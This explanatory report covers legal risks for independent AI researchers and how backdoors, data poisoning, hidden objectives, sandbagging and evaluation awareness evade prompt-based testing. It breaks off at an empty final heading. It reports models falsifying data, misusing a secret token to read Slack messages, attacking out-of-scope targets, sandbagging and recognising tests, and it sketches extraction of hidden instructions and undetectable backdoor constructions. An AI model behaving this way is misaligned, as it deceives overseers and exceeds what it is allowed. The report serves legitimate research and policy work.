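# Legal Uncertainty for Independent Researchers Who Test AI Systems for Deeply Embedded Flaws

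## What is independent testing, and what is a deeply embedded flaw?

Independent testing of an AI system is done by people the developer has not employed, paid or selected. They choose the product, decide what to look for and publish the results without the developer's permission. Academics, security firms, journalists and occasionally artists do this work, often through the same accounts as paying customers. Outside hackers have long tested ordinary software this way, and companies and prosecutors have worked out some rules for them. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), AI safety research had no comparable protection. In many places, a researcher cannot know beforehand whether a test is legal or allowed by the contract for her account. US law matters most because many of the leading developers fall under it.

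### Who tests AI systems

A developer's own staff have the most access, since they can inspect the model, its training data and the results of earlier tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that staff were doing most of the evaluation of proprietary and unreleased models. But staff work for a company with a release date to meet, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

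Contracted evaluators, such as Apollo Research, are outside organizations that test under an agreement with the developer. The public rarely sees the terms, and Brundage and colleagues add that the developer can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators also often have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

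The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to a third group, government bodies that test models before release. Both have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. They answer to a government rather than a client, but they still get early access through the developer.

This report is about independent researchers, who have no contract with the developer for their testing. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, distinguishes first-party testers, who work in-house; second-party testers, who work under contract; and third-party testers, who have no contractual relationship with the provider. But anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms, which are also a contract, though not one for testing. Some developers run access programmes for outside academics, and the applicants they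 select are only partly independent of them.

The argument for independent testing is that readers can trust the results more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes this to the tester's lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. However, testers without these ties usually have less access to the developer's model.

### Flaws that ordinary use does not show

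*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. If it has, the paper calls the event an incident.

A *deeply embedded flaw* is a fault in a model's training, or in its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces), that ordinary use rarely or never reveals. An extreme example would be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attentive user can catch many other flaws by checking a single answer, such as when a chatbot invents a court case or gives a dangerous dose for a common drug. "Deeply embedded flaw" is a descriptive phrase with no legal standing.

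*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a milder, real case. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a publicly downloadable model from a Chinese developer. Its researchers took 50 coding tasks, added irrelevant details about who the code was for in 121 combinations, and sent each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no added detail, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

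No single user could have noticed this, because about one answer in five was vulnerable even without the Tibet phrase, and a programmer in Tibet who received bad code would have had nothing to compare it with. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester who already suspected the phrase would need about 400 answers with it and 400 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that size. A tester who does not know the trigger has to try many phrases, and among 120 harmless ones, about six would pass the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Testing therefore takes a great many prompts, and suspicious results need to be repeated.

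The grading also has some error. A second language model scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on the 85 answers that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause of the flaw either. Its researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, and suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training for political conformity. But because they had run the downloaded model directly, they could trace the flaw to the model itself and rule out any filter that DeepSeek might have placed around its app or paid service. Outsiders cannot rule out filters this way when a model exists only on its developer's servers.

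### Levels of access

How far a tester can trace a fault depends on what she can see. *Black-box* access lets her only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited further information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word it might have produced. *White-box* access lets her examine the whole model: its weights, the internal values it computes while handling an input (activations), and the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has most of this access. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

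Writers disagree about what counts as grey-box access, the middle category. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, as white-box. Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box when the tester supplies only her own examples, and as white-box when she can also redefine the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that runs another company's model and holds the logs and instructions but not the weights. The rest of this report follows Charnock and colleagues' usage, which suits outside researchers best because several developers sell fine-tuning as a service in which customers upload examples but never see the weights.

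Even "black-box" access varies. An invited evaluator may get a version of the model without its safety training, or with the filters switched off, which Charnock and colleagues still class as black-box. An independent researcher normally gets the commercial product, with its filters on and a limit on how fast she can send prompts.

### House rules and good faith

That product comes with *terms of service*, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. The terms usually incorporate a *usage policy*, a list of forbidden uses, so violating the policy breaches the contract. Some clauses were plainly aimed at competitors and data thieves but have a wider reach. Longpre and Appel cite bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which could cover much of the testing for flaws if read broadly.

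These policies and related law often refer to two techniques. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as malware requested as part of a scene in a novel. *Prompt injection* uses an input to make an AI system disregard its operator's instructions. The input may be in a web page or email that the system reads for a user. Legal writers often count jailbreaks as prompt injection, although a jailbreak targets the model's refusals and prompt injection targets the operator's control.

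Criminals use both techniques, and so do people trying to get security flaws fixed. The usual way to tell them apart is by *good faith*. The most influential US definition comes from the Department of Justice, which in 2022 told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Under this definition, a researcher must access a computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of security flaws, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what she learns primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer or more secure.

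The definition is partly circular because it includes the term "good-faith", so whether research qualifies depends mostly on the other conditions. The word "solely" is also strict. A critic whom SC Media quoted at the time objected that it casts doubt on researchers who also want payment or recognition, as nearly all presumably do.

The word "security" is the bigger difficulty for AI. A model that gives racist answers or encourages self-harm has a serious flaw, but nobody has broken into anything. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes extending the Department's definition to "safety research", which includes drawing out any unwanted behaviour that the developer's usage policy normally forbids. The flaw in DeepSeek-R1 falls awkwardly between the two definitions, because insecure code endangers the people who run it, but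 the fault is in what the model writes, not in a computer's defences.

A *safe harbor* is a promise or rule that protects people who meet set conditions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask developers for two. A *legal safe harbor* protects good-faith researchers from legal action, and a *technical safe harbor* protects them from having their accounts suspended or blocked. A developer could grant the first and still shut a researcher out of the product. These promises also reflect the division between security and safety. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, offers its clients one standard safe harbor for security research and another for AI research, and a client may adopt either alone.

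Such promises usually depend on *coordinated disclosure*, in which the researcher reports a flaw to those who can fix it and publishes only after an agreed delay, often 90 days. With AI, it can be hard to identify who can fix a flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on its rivals' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports, which matter to researchers who fear losing their accounts.

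### What a researcher stands to lose

A researcher who gets this wrong may face four different penalties, and protection against one of them may do nothing about the others.

Prosecution is the most serious legal risk, and the government decides whether to pursue it. Under the 2022 policy, breaking an access rule in a website's terms is not enough by itself for federal prosecutors to bring charges. But the policy is not a statute, so it does not bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw it.

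The developer, or someone else who claims an injury, can bring a civil suit. The CFAA allows private claims as well as criminal charges. So does Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. These private claims can proceed even if prosecutors decline to bring charges, and a company's promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor.

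A claim for breach of contract would also go to a civil court, but it rests on the terms the researcher accepted when she opened her account. The developer must show that she broke a term and, if it wants damages, that the breach caused it a loss. It does not have to show that she hacked anything or bypassed an access control.

A company can suspend a researcher's account without going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, gave no warning or reasons when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its images resembled existing works. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. A suspension can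 also disrupt an academic's other projects if they run on the same account. Some researchers say they scale back their plans to avoid the risk.

### An invented case

A single example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a university researcher uses a coding model that its developer offers only as a hosted service. She begins to suspect that the model writes weaker code when a prompt names a certain organisation. She has an ordinary paid account, and nobody at the company has invited her to test it. She plans five steps.

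1. She will send 30,000 automated prompts, about as many as CrowdStrike sent to each model, with and without the organisation's name. This is black-box testing, and the volume is what makes the statistics work.
2. She will try to get the model to reveal its hidden instructions, the text that the developer places ahead of every user's prompt. If the organisation's name appears there, the fault may lie in the instructions and not in the weights. The developer has told the model to keep this text private, so she will need a form of prompt injection.
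3. She will fine-tune a copy of the model through the developer's own service, to see whether a little extra training brings the behaviour out more strongly. This is grey-box access: the copy stays on the developer's servers.
4. She will run the model as an agent, a set-up in which it can execute commands and use the internet, to learn whether weak code also turns up when it builds and installs software by itself. Its actions may now reach computers whose owners have agreed to nothing.
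5. She will publish. Before that she has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait, and whether to release the prompts that produce the weak code or only a description of them.

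## Which flaws stay hidden from someone who can only send prompts?

Testers can find many flaws with prompts alone, including some serious ones. To check for bias, they can send the same job application under two different names a few hundred times and compare the answers. If they try a jailbreak, the forbidden output is enough to show that it worked. If a model continues a newspaper article word for word for several paragraphs, they can confirm that it memorised the text by comparing the output with the original, because passages that long do not match by chance.

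Even faults in agents can be common enough to find by prompting alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that used ambiguous instructions in simulated office software to elicit mistakes. Without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 6.8%. A tester could notice a fault at either rate without access to the model's weights. Another OpenAI test requires little more than a chat window. The tester asks a question that calls for a web search while the search tool is unavailable, then checks whether the answer discloses this.

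In all these cases the tester knows what she is looking for, and the prompts she would think of sending often produce the failure. Five kinds of flaw are harder to find: very rare failures, backdoors, faults that enter through the training data, hidden objectives, and behaviour that changes when a model detects a test. These overlap somewhat. For example, poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor, and a hidden objective may need a trigger, as a backdoor does.

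### Very rare failures

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 999 good answers and then a bad one. Other failures occur only under an unusual combination of circumstances that a tester may never set up.

Suppose that in step 1 of the invented case, the researcher's 30,000 prompts produce no failures. If the prompts are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30,000. Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/30,000, or 0.01%, so she can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 10,000 prompts. But a failure rate near that bound could still mean about 10,000 failures in a product that people use 100 million times. She would need about three million prompts without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

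The calculation also overstates how much her tests can rule out. Half of her prompts leave out the organisation's name, so only 15,000 test the condition she suspects, and the upper bound on the failure rate for that condition is 0.02%. CrowdStrike's design left only 250 prompts for each combination of details, and seeing no failures in 250 prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%. Its repeats of each prompt fairly sample the randomness in the model's answers but don't make the tasks more varied.

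Someone then has to recognise the failure. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 30,000 answers produce about 300 false alarms. A handful of real failures would be mixed in with them, so a person has to read every flagged answer.

OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the final turn of each in a simulation, and used a second model to flag misconduct. The second model flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times, or in 0.063% of tasks. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. At that rate, a tester who tried 1,000 such tasks would have a 53% chance of seeing no serious misconduct. She would also have less information than OpenAI's monitor, which read the model's *chain of thought*, the working text it produces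 before it answers. Apollo Research had access to this text for two days when it tested Astra, and had no access to it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

A larger problem is that the upper bound holds only for prompts like those in the sample. Apollo also ran 20,000 versions of the same task with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. A tester who had sent only those prompts would have put the failure rate below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo measured without the explanation. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar effect in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise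 in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A tester who can only send prompts could easily overlook such a difference in wording, and has no list of the wordings that matter.

### Backdoors

A backdoor may fire every time its trigger appears and never otherwise. It then causes no failures on ordinary prompts, so testing more of them will not reveal it, and the tester has to find the trigger.

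Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads, and that the model's vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences. A researcher who tests one sequence per prompt and sends 30,000 prompts a day would need about 11 million years to try them all.

She can test many candidate triggers in one prompt. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 consecutive three-token sequences, so 30,000 prompts of that length could cover about 30 million candidates. That is still only about one in four million of the possible triggers, and it assumes that the backdoor fires wherever the trigger appears in the text. A good guess about the trigger helps far more than sending more prompts. If she suspects that it is the name of an organisation, she can test 10,000 names with three prompts each, although three prompts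 would reveal only a backdoor that fires nearly every time. The calculation therefore applies to arbitrarily chosen triggers, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden has strong reason to use.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports experiments with backdoored language models. Measurements of the output did not distinguish models with the best-hidden backdoors from clean reference models when the auditor did not know the trigger, but simple queries exposed the backdoor directly when the auditor knew it.

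A backdoor's trigger can be a fixed phrase, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. These are easier to set off by accident than a fixed phrase, but a single bad answer isn't enough to identify them, and blocking one text that sets off the backdoor leaves countless others that still work.

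*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, planted backdoors in models to test whether safety training would remove them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the result as showing that backdoors can persist through the training, and that adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, can hide them instead of removing them. An outsider therefore cannot conclude that a model has no backdoor just because it has been through safety training. *Sleeper Agents* is now mostly of historical interest as a demonstration, since many later experiments have borrowed its method of deliberately building a flawed model to see who can find the flaw.

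### A proof about undetectable backdoors

When a tester fails to find a backdoor, a better method might still find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no better method exists, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company is dishonest and has kept a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

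A classifier h assigns each input x a label, +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

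In the first theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if *one-way functions* exist, every training procedure for classifiers has a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on their existence, though nobody has proved it.

The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing inputs with valid signatures does not help her make new ones, a property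 termed non-replicability in the paper.

In the second theorem, the tester has all the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. But the theorem covers a much narrower class of models, namely networks with a single hidden layer trained by a method called Random Fourier Features, in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed. The trainer follows the method faithfully on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, an assumption also used for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, under a different assumption. Anyone who sees one input that triggers these white-box backdoors can work out how to make others, which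 is not true of the signature version.

None of this shows that any existing model has a backdoor, or that most backdoors are this well hidden. The theorems assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't cover accidental flaws. They are also about classifiers, and the second is particularly far from today's language models, which have many layers whose weights all change in training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box result to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by making small changes to some of their weights and masking the changes with random noise. They note that earlier work also gave a construction for language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

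Kaneko has proved, however, that a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if it enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, because the attacker's training procedure is a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and reconstruct the rule. This helps defenders who already have examples of the trigger at work, but a researcher who can only send prompts has neither the examples nor the weights. The method also does not determine whether a backdoor exists, which Kaneko treats as a separate question.

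The first theorem matters more to a researcher who can only send prompts, even though it does not strictly cover language models. The signature check works the same way regardless of the classifier's internals. A company that runs a language model on its own servers could put such a check in ordinary software in front of the model, and no realistic number of queries would reveal it. Prompting therefore cannot rule out deliberate concealment by a developer. Judging how likely such concealment is requires other evidence.

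### Faults that enter through the training data

Even an honest developer's model can have a backdoor. Developers train models on text from the public web, and an outsider who controls some of that text can try to plant a trigger in it, which is called *data poisoning*. Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

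Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, which is harmless and easy to measure.

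The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. For those largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

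In these follow-up experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger seldom set off the backdoor. This makes the trigger harder to find, since a tester who comes close usually gets no sign of it. Souly and colleagues also found that the models' behavior was close to normal without the trigger.

The number 250 warrants caution because gibberish is simple to teach a model and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The experiment shows that poisoning can take a small absolute number of documents, but not that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way or that the backdoor would survive everything a developer does before release.

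Training data can also pass on a trait that nobody put there on purpose. Developers often train one model, the *student*, on text that another model, the *teacher*, has produced. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect of this training that they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiment. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, so anyone who inspected the training data would see only numbers. After they fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

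Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal values in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers most easily by learning the same internal shift, which also affects its answers about animals. A student built on a different model represents things differently, so the trait usually does not carry over. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent work that found transfer between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

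The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 examples per data set and 50 questions, each asked 100 times. In one version they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of its answers named the wolf. Afterwards, 50.4% did when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but only 12.9% did without those instructions. The effect also appeared only with *LoRA*, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the model, and not when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with LoRA.

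Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way for traits to spread. That seems right for the open models they tested but is less clear for commercial ones, because Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, have since reported a related route in which the student receives no text from the biased model. The biased model only scores the student's attempts, and the trait passes through those scores.

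An effect that depends on the opening instructions may be absent from most uses of a product, and a tester who can only send prompts may miss it for the same reason. She also has to test for the right trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in experiments with 30 colours among other traits, that a teacher's preference can surface in the student as a related one, so a test for the original preference alone can miss it. The worry is about more consequential traits than a favourite colour, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and a tester has little idea in advance which of them to look for.

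### Hidden objectives

A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model has learned and pursues without disclosing it. It can arise by accident, when training rewards something slightly different from what the developer wanted, or someone can train it in deliberately. Outputs are poor evidence of a hidden objective because a helpful answer is consistent with many goals. A model that favours a certain company may answer 99 questions out of 100 identically to a model with no such preference. Asking the model about its goals tests only how it has learned to answer such questions.

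A *secret loyalty* is a hidden objective that serves a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger built models with a narrow secret loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 60,237 invented conversations. The model was to encourage users to act, even violently, if they already held extreme views and acting on those views would benefit a certain politician. In all other cases it was to behave like a normal assistant, so the training data included many near misses in which the model refused, such as conversations with the same kind of user but a different politician.

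The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit and at most 1% of conversations about another politician. In ordinary conversations, the models were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Lamerton and Roger then applied five prompting techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. They varied how much the auditor knew. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, or only that it might have a secret loyalty. Even auditors who knew which kind of user would trigger the loyalty, but not which politician the model favoured, detected nothing. When auditors knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17%, and many combinations of technique and model still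 detected nothing.

Each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge had only 30 answers, so a technique with a true detection rate of nearly 10% could still have detected nothing. The researcher in the invented case could send a thousand times as many prompts, but more of the same kind would not help her much, because the loyalty depends on a type of conversation that the techniques rarely reproduced. Lamerton and Roger summarise an earlier exercise in which auditors looked for a different hidden objective. Direct questions also failed there, while auditors with access to the model's internals could recover the objective.

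Even a correct suspicion is hard to confirm. When an automated auditor received both the politician's name and the activating conditions, the three loyal models behaved as trained in 40% to 50% of audits, but the smallest of the original models, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking answers in 70%. Comparing results across different names worked better. On the middle-sized model, the same five techniques drew out the behaviour in 18% of answers when the prompts named the right politician and in 4% to 8% when they named any of four others. The researcher in the invented case can make a similar comparison, sending each task with and without the organisation's name, because she already has a name to try.

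Lamerton and Roger planted this loyalty themselves, so their results are about what auditors would miss in such a model and are not evidence that a company has released one.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first informal observation of it to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, which wrote during a task that an odd sentence might be a joke or a check on whether it was paying attention. By 2025 researchers had measured the ability on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

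Newer models often mention being tested. Apollo found such remarks in Astra's chain of thought in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%. Given these rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model voices evaluation awareness significantly more than earlier ones did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model voiced such awareness too often.

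The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and effects elsewhere were limited, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two findings that suggest recognition has little effect. In one study, only five of 25 models complied noticeably more or less when they seemed to be under observation, even though a gap of one percentage point counted as noticeable. Another found that voiced awareness of being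 tested had little effect on behaviour.

For now, it seems safest to assume that test recognition makes good results less informative, though nobody can say precisely by how much. Bad results are also affected, but less so. The UK AI Security Institute noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, sometimes correctly, and that attacks it made only when it had correctly recognized a simulation would be weaker evidence about real settings.

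An independent researcher has some advantages over an invited evaluator in keeping a model from recognizing a test. She uses the same product as customers, and her coding tasks look more like ordinary work than a staged hacking exercise does. But 30,000 prompts built from one template don't look much like ordinary use, and without the full chain of thought she cannot count how often it refers to a test. She could place some of the tasks inside real project files and compare the failure rates. If the model wrote worse code there, test recognition would be one possible explanation, along with the longer input and the extra material in it.

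## What does deeper access reveal?

Casper and colleagues made the standard argument for deeper access in 2024. A tester who can only send prompts has to guess which inputs matter and cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. If she asks the model to explain an answer, the explanation often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. Testing with prompts also cannot prove that a fault is absent, but someone who understands the computation may find evidence of its absence.

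Their example is a model that might pander to users by echoing their politics. If no classifier could detect from the model's internal values whether a user had said she was liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to her politics. The example is somewhat unrealistic, because a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact internally. An auditor would usually find the information there and still have to work out whether the model uses it.

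*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. Black-box testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Casper and colleagues would not deny this, but the two papers disagree about how much each further level of access adds, which depends heavily on the level and the flaw.

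### Output probabilities

A tester who can read the probabilities of the possible next tokens can measure how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses these probabilities to measure memorisation. The tester gives the model a passage from a book and multiplies the probabilities of the book's next 50 tokens, which gives the chance that the model would reproduce all 50 exactly. The paper treats even 0.5% as unusually high. A tester who relied on sampling would need about 200 attempts on average to see a passage with that probability once, and about a million if the probability were one in a million.

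The researcher in the invented case could use the same method if her service allowed it. She could give the model a half-written program that stops where the next token determines whether it calls a safe function or an unsafe one, then compare the probabilities of the two functions with and without the organisation's name. One pair of queries would replace hundreds of sampled answers at that point in the program. But the method only works for failures she can specify in advance, and code can be insecure in many ways.

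AI services differ in which token probabilities they show. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT gave probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each step, and Gemini gave none. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), the services of OpenAI and DeepSeek report probabilities only for the tokens in the answer the model gave. A tester can estimate missing probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) did this with up to 16 samples for each of about three million snippets of text, which was enough to test a model's origins because the test needs only a rough ranking. Estimating the probability of a very rare output, however, would still take a very large number of samples.

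### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. A model is *sandbagging* when it performs below its ability on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability from testers. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using prompts, transcripts and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers.

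In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by labeling every model a sandbagger.

The training itself worked better than that score suggests. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbaggers to full performance, although training on other tasks did not help. But the demonstration sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons.

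The researcher in the invented case faces the same ambiguity in step 3. If her fine-tuned copy writes weaker code, she may have amplified an existing fault or taught the model a new one. To have any chance of telling which, she would need a second copy trained on similar examples that don't mention the organisation.

### Reasoning text and versions without safeguards

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not solve the problem or had learned to get it wrong. Charnock and colleagues point out that the unedited chain of thought can help distinguish the two, because the correct solution may appear in it before the wrong answer. Reading it does not help when the fault never appears in the text. In the sandbagging exercise, the red team had trained underperformance directly into its models, so this method could not expose it.

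A *helpful-only* version of a model lacks the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Testing this version shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Switching off the filters lets a tester separate their effects from the model's. If the hosted coding model still wrote weak code with its filters off, the researcher could attribute the fault to the model or its instructions.

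As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of cases in which developers had given invited assessors the chain of thought, helpful-only versions of models, a few unpublished documents, one staff interview and private assurances on specific claims. They knew of none in which a developer had given outside assessors the activations or weights.

### Searching the weights for backdoors

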